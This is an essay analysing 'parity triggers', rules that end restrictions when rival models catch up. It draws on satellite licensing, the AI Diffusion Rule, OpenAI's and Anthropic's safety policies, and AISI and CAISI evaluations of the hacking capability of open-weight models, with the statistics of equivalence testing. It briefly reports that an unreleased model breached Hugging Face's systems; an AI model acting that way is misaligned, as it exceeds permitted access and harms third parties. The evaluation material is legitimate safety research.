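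The new rule sorts satellites by whether customers can already get comparable data elsewhere. It concerns "unenhanced" data, meaning images that no one has yet analyzed or combined with other information. The license counts below are from NOAA's *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023).

| Tier | Who already offers comparable data | Main conditions | Licenses, second quarter of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
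| 1 | A source that NOAA does not license, such as a foreign company | Only the minimum that applies to every licensee | 74 |
| 2 | Only companies that NOAA licenses | Obey temporary government orders to limit imaging; get the owner's consent before taking detailed images of another object in orbit | 1 |
| 3 | Nobody | The Tier 2 conditions, plus temporary restrictions written for that satellite | 22 |

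Tiers 1 and 2 differ in whether NOAA can control the alternative source. If every company with a certain capability holds a NOAA license, an order to stop photographing a war zone can keep those pictures off the market. Once a foreign company sells the same pictures, the order mostly hurts American firms. When another American company matches a capability, the special restrictions of Tier 3 therefore end, but the government can still order a temporary halt.

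eCFR's *Part 960—Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) defines the terms commercially. Data are "substantially the same" if they are a market substitute, considering their detail, the wavelengths covered, how often the satellite can take images and any limits that foreign governments impose. Data are "available" if someone other than a government can readily and consistently obtain them. NOAA at one point excluded India's Cartosat-3 under the second definition because India tightly restricted access to its images. The satellite's black-and-white images had 0.25-meter detail, finer than those of any optical satellite in NOAA's 2023 list.

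NOAA publishes the foreign systems it uses as benchmarks, and the Office of Space Commerce promises in *Tier Categorization* to provide updates at least every quarter. The benchmarks come entirely from open sources, and companies can submit evidence of new foreign products through an online form. When foreign systems improve, the Secretary of Commerce can move an American satellite to a lower tier. A satellite moves to a higher tier only if the company asks to change its license, for example to operate a better sensor.

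The radar benchmark shows how such a list can work. NOAA compares radar satellites by information density, which combines how fine the detail is with how clearly the signal stands out from noise. It treats two results as comparable if they are within 25% of each other. In the second quarter of 2023, it raised the figure for ICEYE, a Finnish company, to 115 bits per square meter after ICEYE advertised a better product. If NOAA calculates the 25% from ICEYE's figure, an American radar with up to about 144 bits per square meter would count as already matched.

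That margin is generous, but it can't cause the drift described earlier, in which each released model becomes the benchmark for a slightly better one. American satellites don't count toward Tier 1, so a radar that benefits from the margin never becomes the benchmark for the next radar.

The same regulation separately bars licensees from distributing images of Israel finer than the resolution the Secretary has most recently listed as available from commercial sources. This limit loosens each time a commercial supplier improves and the Secretary updates the figure, rather than ending all at once. A 2025 US rule on exports of AI model weights used a similar idea.

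### Why NOAA added a time limit

NOAA explained that a parity trigger alone would leave American companies level with foreign competitors at best, even if it loosened each restriction as soon as those competitors caught up. If NOAA let American radar operators sell images at 0.24-meter resolution, customers who wanted finer images would still have a reason to go abroad. NOAA suspected that strict rules had already led some operators to set up overseas. If so, the restrictions had helped create the foreign competition that made them ineffective.

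The rule therefore makes restrictions on unmatched satellites temporary. The Defense or State Department can ask for a special condition lasting up to one year. Commerce can extend it twice, for a year each time, if the requesting department shows it is still needed. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or State can request an extension, and the Secretary cannot delegate that decision. NOAA wanted to give the government time to learn how to protect itself from the new technology, for instance by changing how it runs its own operations.

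The one-year period begins when the company first delivers data good enough for evaluating the satellite, or when the department gets comparable data from another source, if that is earlier. This is a good starting point because a period that began with the license could have run out before launch. The time limit on a restriction meant to give software defenders time to prepare could similarly start when they get the model.

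The first three-year limit expired on July 19, 2023. In August the government announced that it had removed 39 conditions, including all the temporary ones on X-band radar, which ICEYE and several other commercial operators use. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses* (2023), the government also narrowed the geographic limits on certain kinds of imaging to less than 1% of the Earth's surface and dropped some restrictions on photographing objects in space and on returning quickly to the same target.

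This substantially changed what the radar company Umbra could sell. Its chief operating officer said in Breaking Defense's *NOAA eases licensing restrictions on commercial remote sensing* that Umbra could previously sell its most complete data at resolutions finer than 25 centimeters only to the US government. Its satellites could reach about 16 centimeters, and it could now sell those images to other customers too.

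The deadline seems to have been the main reason the restrictions ended. The Office of Space Commerce gave the three-year limit as its reason, and it described the affected satellites as unmatched. However, a Commerce official told Breaking Defense that the process showed how government could adapt to international competition. NOAA had also raised the ICEYE benchmark at about the same time, so some of the radar restrictions might have ended soon without the deadline. But under a parity trigger with no time limit, Umbra would have had to wait for NOAA to conclude that a foreign competitor had caught up.

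The government kept a few conditions at the Defense Secretary's request, and the Secretary must justify them again each year. It didn't publish a full list of what it removed because it writes Tier 3 conditions separately for each company, so outsiders can't easily check whether the remaining restrictions still protect anything.

The system also needs staff to keep its comparisons current. In March 2025, industry sources told Breaking Defense (2025) that the Office of Space Commerce, which by then included the satellite licensing staff, had lost 25% to 30% of its roughly 60 employees. If a short-staffed agency misses an improvement abroad, an American company stays in a stricter tier than it should.

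### The naval treaty of 1936

Treaties have used similar clauses for a different purpose. In the Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, Britain, France and the United States limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had left the negotiations, so the treaty allowed larger guns if Japan or Italy had not accepted the limit by April 1937, and let members exceed the treaty's limits if an outside country did. The first condition was met, and the gun limit rose to 16 inches. In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan to confirm that it wasn't building larger ships. Japan refused, and in June they raised the tonnage limit to 45,000. They had no proof of what Japan was building, but it was secretly constructing the battleship *Yamato*, which would displace more than 60,000 tons. The members loosened their limits so that their own fleets could keep up, and a secret Japanese battleship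 was a good reason to do that. A parity trigger for vetted access ends a restriction because it no longer keeps much from misusers, so a secret AI model that no misuser can reach is a poor reason to release another one.

### What changes when the product is an AI model

The "sufficient quantity" criterion changes most for AI models. A factory can make only so many wafer saws, so a few foreign machines might not meet a country's military needs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can copy it at almost no cost, so use is limited by the processors, money and skill needed to run it rather than by the number of copies. A drafter could ask whether the people the restriction targets can run the outside model often enough to cause the harm in question. A criminal who needs one working attack might need only a few hours on rented processors, while someone who wants to search thousands of programs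 for flaws needs far more. The criterion stays closer to its original meaning for closed models, because the developer controls how much customers can use them.

The president's duty to negotiate would also work differently for open-weight models. A foreign government can stop its companies from exporting machine tools, and perhaps make a developer withdraw a closed model, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. At most, eighteen months of talks might affect the next release. For open weights, an override would make more sense if the government had to spend that time on defense, which is the purpose of NOAA's temporary conditions, and report what it had achieved.

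Part 768 requires the alternative to come from a non-US source. That makes sense when the aim is to deny goods to particular countries and the government controls what American companies export. It is a poor fit for preventing misuse, because a criminal can download American weights as easily as Chinese ones. NOAA considers whether the alternative comes from someone outside the regulator's control. That test is more useful, although "control" would need to mean control over what users can now do, not just legal authority over the developer.

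These programs' treatment of restricted alternatives would also suit AI. Part 768 ordinarily excludes products that an ally sells only under license, and NOAA declined to count an Indian satellite whose images few customers could get. Likewise, a model that a rival offers only to its own vetted customers would not count as available. The judge would have to check that the rival's vetting is real, just as officials applying Part 768 check for a comparable authorization from a cooperating government.

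Speed is a bigger problem for AI than for either precedent. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, so an assessment that took GAO's average of 16 months would probably end after the restricted model was outdated. Even the four-month deadline could use up much of the time between model generations. NOAA's approach of continuously maintaining benchmarks is more promising than opening a new investigation for every claim, but it would be harder to apply to AI. Satellite operators advertise figures such as resolution, which NOAA can compare without buying images, whereas someone has to test an AI model, and the result depends partly on how well they do it.

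## Where do such conditions appear in AI rules and company policies?

The closest thing to a parity trigger in AI law was a short-lived exemption in a US export rule of January 2025. It let a company send a closed model's weights abroad without a license if someone had already published an open-weight model trained with more computing power. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies also refer to rivals, but these provisions mainly give the companies discretion rather than require them to lift restrictions.

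### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and dealt mostly with exports of advanced chips. In its official summary, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) also announced a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models" (dual-use models have both civilian and military uses). The control covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps, such as multiplications).

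The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) generally required companies to get a license before sending such weights abroad. It made an exception for companies based in approved countries if they kept the weights in a sufficiently secure facility. It also covered weights that foreign companies produced using advanced chips under US jurisdiction. Data-center operators with special authorization could still let customers use the models through a programming interface, so the rule mainly restricted who could hold a copy of the weights.

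The control did not cover published weights. A company could therefore put a model online for anyone to download, yet need a license to send the same file privately to one foreign customer. This was a problem if an open-weight model was more advanced than a controlled closed one, because the license requirement would keep foreign buyers from the weaker model even though they could download the stronger one.

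The exemption dealt with this by comparing training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. Let C be the figure for a closed model, and O the figure for the most advanced published open-weight model. The closed model needed a license only if

C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ O.

Suppose the most advanced open-weight model was trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit is then 10²⁶, and two closed models trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ operations both need licenses. If someone then publishes an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit rises to that figure. The smaller closed model no longer needs a license, and neither does any other closed model below the new limit, whoever made it. The larger closed model still needs a license.

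This was much simpler than the foreign availability procedure because nobody had to file a claim or wait for an assessment. An American open-weight model could also raise the limit, just as a foreign one could. Only published models counted in the comparison, so exempting a closed model could not by itself raise the limit. Nobody can recall published weights, so the limit was unlikely to fall once it had risen.

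### Why training compute is a poor stand-in

Counting operations is practical because a developer can plan the figure before training starts, and nobody has to agree on a test of hacking ability. But developers keep getting more out of each operation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates what it means by a normal rate of progress with a year in which developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods. At that rate of efficiency improvement, an open-weight model trained with about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations could match a closed model trained a year earlier with 2 × 10²⁶. The limit would stay at 10²⁶, so the closed model would remain restricted even though anyone could download an equally capable one.

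The opposite mistake is also possible. If a developer wastefully used 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train an open-weight model, restrictions would end on a much better closed model trained with 2.9 × 10²⁶.

Companies can also improve a model after the main training run. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI noted that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new run. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can pass on abilities that took far more computing power to develop. Two models trained with the same number of operations may also differ greatly at a particular task, because one developer trained on more code or spent longer on security exercises. A parity trigger for exploit development therefore needs to be based on performance at that task, which the total number of training operations doesn't measure.

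The total can also be hard to check. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters and 100 trillion tokens would come out at

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters, but not the tokens it was trained on. An exporter who wanted to use the exemption might have had to guess or trust the open-weight developer's own figure.

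The exemption was barely tested because the government stopped enforcing the whole rule in May 2025, four months after issuing it. That spring's federal regulatory agenda included an entry for rescinding it. The rule is still a useful drafting example because it shows that officials were willing to let a rival's release end an AI restriction without a further decision, at least when the restriction concerned exports and the comparison was a single number.

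### OpenAI's clause on rivals without safeguards

In April 2025, OpenAI put a clause about rivals into its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs. The framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open up new ones. The clause applies if another developer develops or releases a system at either level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on four conditions:

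- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The clause resembles a parity trigger, but a rival's model only has to reach the same broad capability level as OpenAI's. OpenAI could in principle invoke the clause when the rival's model had barely reached High and its own was close to Critical. The condition on overall risk should rule out the worst cases, since a much stronger model with weaker safeguards would probably add a lot of risk. But OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

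The focus on missing safeguards is sensible because, as the comparison of GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 suggested, a capable model that refuses dangerous requests may be of little use to misusers. It is less clear why a system that a rival has developed but not released should count, since misusers can't reach it. A company might still worry about accidents inside the rival's laboratory, but loosening its own safeguards wouldn't reduce that risk.

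Keeping safeguards "more protective" than a rival's may also be a weak requirement. If the rival has published an open-weight model and users can easily remove its protections, almost any monitoring or refusal at OpenAI would meet it. Nearly all the constraint then has to come from the condition on overall risk, which has the same difficulty with a worsening baseline as any other marginal risk test.

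Under another passage in the framework, which gets less attention, the Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes public evidence about other companies' safeguards. The group considers this risk in every such decision, and the four conditions don't apply to it. OpenAI could therefore give some weight to a rival's weak safeguards without announcing an adjustment. Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight it has given them in practice.

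The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported objections to it and named Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, among the framework's critics. The basic worry is a race to the bottom on safety, which OpenAI acknowledged by presenting the last condition as a way to avoid one. The clause still has some value. The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI could weaken it at any time, but promising to announce a change and explain why risk won't rise at least makes it more embarrassing to retreat quietly.

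It is uncertain whether the clause will last. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems and another, Astra, had shown signs of reaching the Critical level for hacking. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and referred readers to the April 2025 framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a further framework, still in preparation, for documenting safety before and during training. None of these announcements settled whether the clause would stay.

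The clause matters more now than it did in 2025, when OpenAI had no model at the Critical level. If the rewritten framework keeps the clause unchanged, a rival that released an equally dangerous hacking model without safeguards would give OpenAI grounds to loosen its own safeguards on Astra.

### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It dropped this promise in February 2026 with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its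 ability to do safety research.

An appendix lists three commitments that do depend on competitors. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. The definition does not include hacking skill, so the appendix would not determine who gets access to a model such as Mythos.

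Anthropic's policy includes a commitment for when the company is ahead. If it has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This part of the policy most resembles a parity trigger, although the restriction that ends is the company's own promise to wait.

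Under this promise, uncertainty about rivals makes a delay less likely to start and easier to end. The promise binds Anthropic only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close behind, and it stops binding once Anthropic no longer believes it has that lead. Suppose Anthropic starts a delay in March and learns in June that a rival will probably finish a similar model in August. It may resume in June, two months before the rival has the model and perhaps much longer before the public can use it. A parity trigger that counted only available models would not yet have ended the delay.

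Anthropic also makes a commitment about careful competitors. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and delay until it does. Because the condition requires this of every such competitor, Anthropic has to keep up if its only rival is careful. If a second rival arrives and takes few precautions, the obligation ends, even though the first rival is as careful as before.

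The remaining commitment has no such gap, but it is weaker. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its current safeguards or replace them with ones at least as robust. These safeguards include classifiers, and access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers. The promise therefore covers vetted access, and it has no exception if a rival releases an equal model. Anthropic's policy doesn't list hacking as a separate dangerous capability, so it contains no similar promise about vetted access to hacking tools.

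### Who decides whether Anthropic has a lead

Anthropic decides whether one of these scenarios applies. It expects that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. The Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy. The officer and the chief executive have the final say on the company's regular risk reports and the plans that follow from them.

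The process is stricter if Anthropic wants to rely heavily on marginal risk. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board, must then explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also considers the risk from the whole industry high, it must describe how its models and precautions compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from going ahead and what it has done to warn the public and policymakers. It has separately promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. This partly meets Alaga and Chen's request, since readers would see the total risk as well as the increase.

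Outsiders may still disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August risk report with access to private company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

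On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. A company that expects to meet the threshold soon may well count as one that "will imminently develop" a highly capable model.

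Even so, the promise to delay probably didn't bind Anthropic at that point. The promise required clear evidence that no competitor was close, and *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described similar, though less alarming, signs of acceleration at OpenAI. It is unclear whether Anthropic thought the appendix applied.

Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that its safety and security work could keep up. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that the delay would last six weeks, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend it if he was dissatisfied with progress by January. The delay has a set length with a review at the end, and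 a rival's release would not automatically shorten it. When Anthropic (2026) revised its policy in April, it clarified that it could pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate.

### Are conditional promises better than none?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) gave version 3 a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises a company won't keep. It liked the new risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. Its main concern was that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adequate replacements.

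The case for conditional promises is strongest when every developer would like to slow down but none wants to do it alone. Commercial pressure may then lead a developer to break a promise to wait whatever happens. A promise to be as careful as its rivals is easier to keep and rewards them for being careful. But this works only if companies can show each other what they are doing. If they can't, each may conclude that it lacks "strong evidence" about the others and so doesn't have to wait.

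Anthropic's theory of how it influences the industry is slightly at odds with this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts recruits because of it and so pushes its competitors to follow. He thinks the effect is strongest when the company is in the lead. If he's right, an unconditional promise from a leading developer might do more good than the policy's rationale allows for. Whether other developers do anything similar to the November pause could provide some evidence, but six weeks is a short test.

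### Which restrictions would actually end?

The US rule and the two company policies all refer to what other developers have done, yet they have quite different effects.

| Provision | What a rival's progress can do | Is the effect automatic? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule exemption | End an export restriction on a closed model's weights | Yes | Nobody has to make a finding |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | Loosen the safeguards OpenAI requires | No, OpenAI may leave them alone | OpenAI's leadership |
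| Anthropic's promise when it leads | Release Anthropic from a promise to delay | The promise lapses, but Anthropic may keep waiting | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals | Release Anthropic from a promise to delay, if a careless rival appears | The promise lapses, but Anthropic may keep waiting | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's marginal risk process | Help justify going ahead when industry-wide risk is high | No | Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

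None of these rules or policies would require a company to open a restricted hacking tool to people it hasn't vetted. The Diffusion Rule came closest, but it would have let a developer export the weights without requiring it to. A security researcher who failed OpenAI's or Anthropic's vetting could not use either company's policy to demand access after a rival caught up. The company clauses give a developer more discretion to drop a precaution, whereas a parity trigger limits its discretion to keep a restriction.

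These provisions could still help someone draft a trigger. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards would fit well into the definition of a comparator. Anthropic's rule that its board and trustees must approve decisions based heavily on marginal risk would suit cases where ending vetted access also removes safeguards. The Diffusion Rule offers a way to avoid long investigations, if drafters can find a better measure than training compute.

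### Bills before Congress

Parity triggers don't seem to be a prominent part of the debate in Congress in late 2026. In November, Representative Lori Trahan released an updated version of her FRONTIER Act, one of the main proposals for regulating leading AI developers. Hashim and colleagues highlighted its federal floor for AI legislation and its new category of catastrophic risk from AI systems that build their own successors. Neither concerns what should happen to a restriction when a rival catches up.

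Anthropic had also circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) described it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. His main complaint was how much state law it would override.

Amodei's November essay gives a clearer idea of what Anthropic wants from legislation. He proposes risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and government measures to pace the most advanced development. None of these five principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses one by one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, would end restrictions when rival models catch up.

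## How can two models be shown to be equal in a restricted capability?

A parity trigger relies on comparing two models' scores, which depend on the test as well as the models. Two models can tie on easy tasks and differ widely on hard ones, and the same model can score much higher when testers give it more time or better tools. In July 2026 the British and American testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, each assessed Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. Their reports come closest so far to the finding a parity trigger would require, although neither institute set out to prove that two models were equal.

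### Training compute and general indexes

Training compute, which the Diffusion Rule uses, is a poor measure of a particular skill. For example, SemiAnalysis notes that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that every improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills. A rule that counted only the operations in the main training run would have treated the two models as equal.

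A general capability index combines many benchmarks into one number. CAISI's version comes from item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for comparing exam candidates. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI scales its index so that 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%. The method is useful when models have taken partly different tests, because it accounts for differences in the tests' difficulty. But it gives each model only one ability score, so a model that is excellent at science and mediocre at writing exploits gets a score somewhere in between.

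CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much this can hide. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult hacking puzzles, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
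| CTF-Archive | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 scored within two points of Mythos Preview on science questions, but little more than a third as high as Mythos Preview on developing exploits. An index made up mostly of science questions would have given the two models similar scores.

The evidence doesn't support correcting for this by assuming that rivals always take a bit longer to catch up in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months in October 2026, whereas in May Epoch AI had found a four-month lag in general capability. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2. The model's overall ability resembled that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, but its hacking ability resembled that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. These estimates cover different models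 and dates, so they may all be right.

### Short tasks and long simulated attacks

The alternative is to test the restricted capability itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this with a set of short tasks and with long attacks on simulated networks. It compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models released earlier.

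Each of the 70 short tasks tested a specific skill, such as web exploitation, cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI rated 18 as suitable for a technical person who knew little about security, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

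AISI has 96 of these tasks but used 70 so that it could compare the results with older ones. When it ran all 96 with 50 million tokens per task, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The main long attack, "The Last Ones", takes place on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until it stalled at step 11. It got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time.

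AISI estimated from these results that the capability lag (the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally good open-weight model) was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured through most of 2025. The shorter lag matters to defenders, but a trigger requires a rival to match the particular model that is restricted. If that model had been Opus 4.6, a trigger based on the short tasks might have fired when GLM-5.2 came out, but one based on "The Last Ones" would not have.

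AISI considered the long attack weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The steps come in sequence, so a model that fails at step 12 gets no credit for what it could have done at step 20. The reason for the stall hardly matters to an unskilled criminal who wants the whole attack done automatically. But a skilled criminal could help the model past step 12, so the short tasks may be a better guide to how useful the model would be to them.

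The simulated networks are also easier than many real ones, since they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The short tasks, like those in Cybench, are too easy to distinguish between the strongest models. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time, even on the longest of these tasks.

AISI also cautioned that it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had made no special effort to get the best out of them. It added that GLM-5.2 matching models from February didn't show whether later open-weight models would reproduce the bigger jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made since.

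CAISI used different tests and also concluded that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, which makes that finding more credible. But CAISI's cyber tests involved puzzles and exploit development rather than a long attack on a network, so they couldn't confirm AISI's less favorable result.

Both institutes had to worry that models had already seen the test questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private, GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open-weight models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on the public questions, or on very similar ones. Part of the private gap could come from how the models were run, since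 testers often use outside hosting companies for open-weight models, and faulty setups there can lower the scores. Still, a judge who relied on a public test would risk ending a restriction because a rival had practiced for the test.

### Results in the field

Ultimately, what people can do with a model against real systems matters most. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works for the US government, came fairly close to measuring this. It ran 18 models as autonomous attackers on a realistic company network and scored them from the network's own logs. Only one completed the full attack. Booz Allen sells cyber defense, so it has some interest in alarming results, but scoring from logs is a good idea because a model's own account of its success can be false.

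Tests on real software can also give different results from short tasks. The security company Irregular tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and reported, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, strong results on short tasks but no verified success against real targets. AISI had several leading models look for weaknesses in a copy of its own systems, and every one found something worth fixing, though their strengths differed. This result is encouraging for defenders but too coarse to establish that any two of the models were equal.

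Actual crimes make a poor trigger for lifting restrictions, though they would be still more realistic. Victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, and the number of attacks also depends on who is attacking and how well the targets have patched their software. The evidence would arrive only after people had been harmed. It is better used to check whether the laboratory tests measure the right thing.

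Short tasks seem the best main test for the trigger because a judge can run hundreds of them. If the restriction aims to prevent complete, automated intrusions, a long simulated attack could be a second required test.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

Suppose an open-weight model solves 33 of 70 tasks and the restricted model M solves 35, with one attempt each. These are invented figures. The scores are 47% and 50%, so the rival is about three points behind. If we treat the results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

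√(0.471 × 0.529 / 70 + 0.500 × 0.500 / 70) ≈ 0.084,

or 8.4 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −19 to +14 points.

The interval includes zero, so the difference between the models is not significant. But it also includes −19, so the data are consistent with a rival that is much worse than M as well as with one that is just as good.

A rule that accepted "no significant difference" as parity would also reward bad testing, because anyone who wanted the restriction to end could run a smaller test. If the rival solves 3 of 10 tasks and M solves 6, the difference is not statistically significant, although M solved twice as many.

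An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The judge states a margin and finds parity only if the data rule out a larger gap. A parity trigger needs just one side of this test, called a non-inferiority test, because a rival that is better than M should also count. With a one-sided 5% test, the judge subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the measured difference. In the example, that gives about −17 points, so the judge cannot conclude that the rival is no more than 10 points below M.

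Defining a parity trigger as a simple inequality leaves open how to handle uncertainty in the scores. Scores of 47% and 50% are within a five-point margin, but they are measurements, and the true gap could be larger. If the rule uses the measured scores, luck may decide whether the restriction ends. If the rule requires proof that the gap is within the margin, the restriction stays in place when the results are inconclusive. If it instead requires the developer to prove that a gap remains, inconclusive results end the restriction. When two models are similar, a test of 70 tasks may not be enough to prove either claim.

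The number of tasks needed for proof can be large. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, sets out planning formulas for comparing a compressed model with its original, and they work equally well here. For two independent samples, the number of tasks per model is

n = 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / m²,

where p is the models' success rate and m the margin. The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly finding parity to 5% when the rival is worse by exactly the margin. The 0.842 gives a truly equal rival an 80% chance of passing. With p at 50% and m at 10 points, n comes to about 310. With only 70 tasks, a truly equal rival would pass about one time in three.

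Giving both models the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed, because the judge can compare the models using only the tasks where their results differ. In the formula, the share of such tasks replaces 2p(1 − p). If each model solved 50% of the tasks and their results were unrelated, they would differ on half the tasks, but real models tend to fail the same tasks. If they differ on 20%, the judge needs about 124 tasks instead of 310.

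| Margin | Rival's true position | Tasks per model, independent samples | Tasks, both models on the same ones, differing on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Equal to M | 310 | 124 |
| 10 points | 3 points worse | about 630 | about 250 |
| 5 points | Equal to M | about 1,240 | about 495 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks needed. The test must also be longer if the rival is slightly worse than M but still within the margin, because its true score is closer to the limit.

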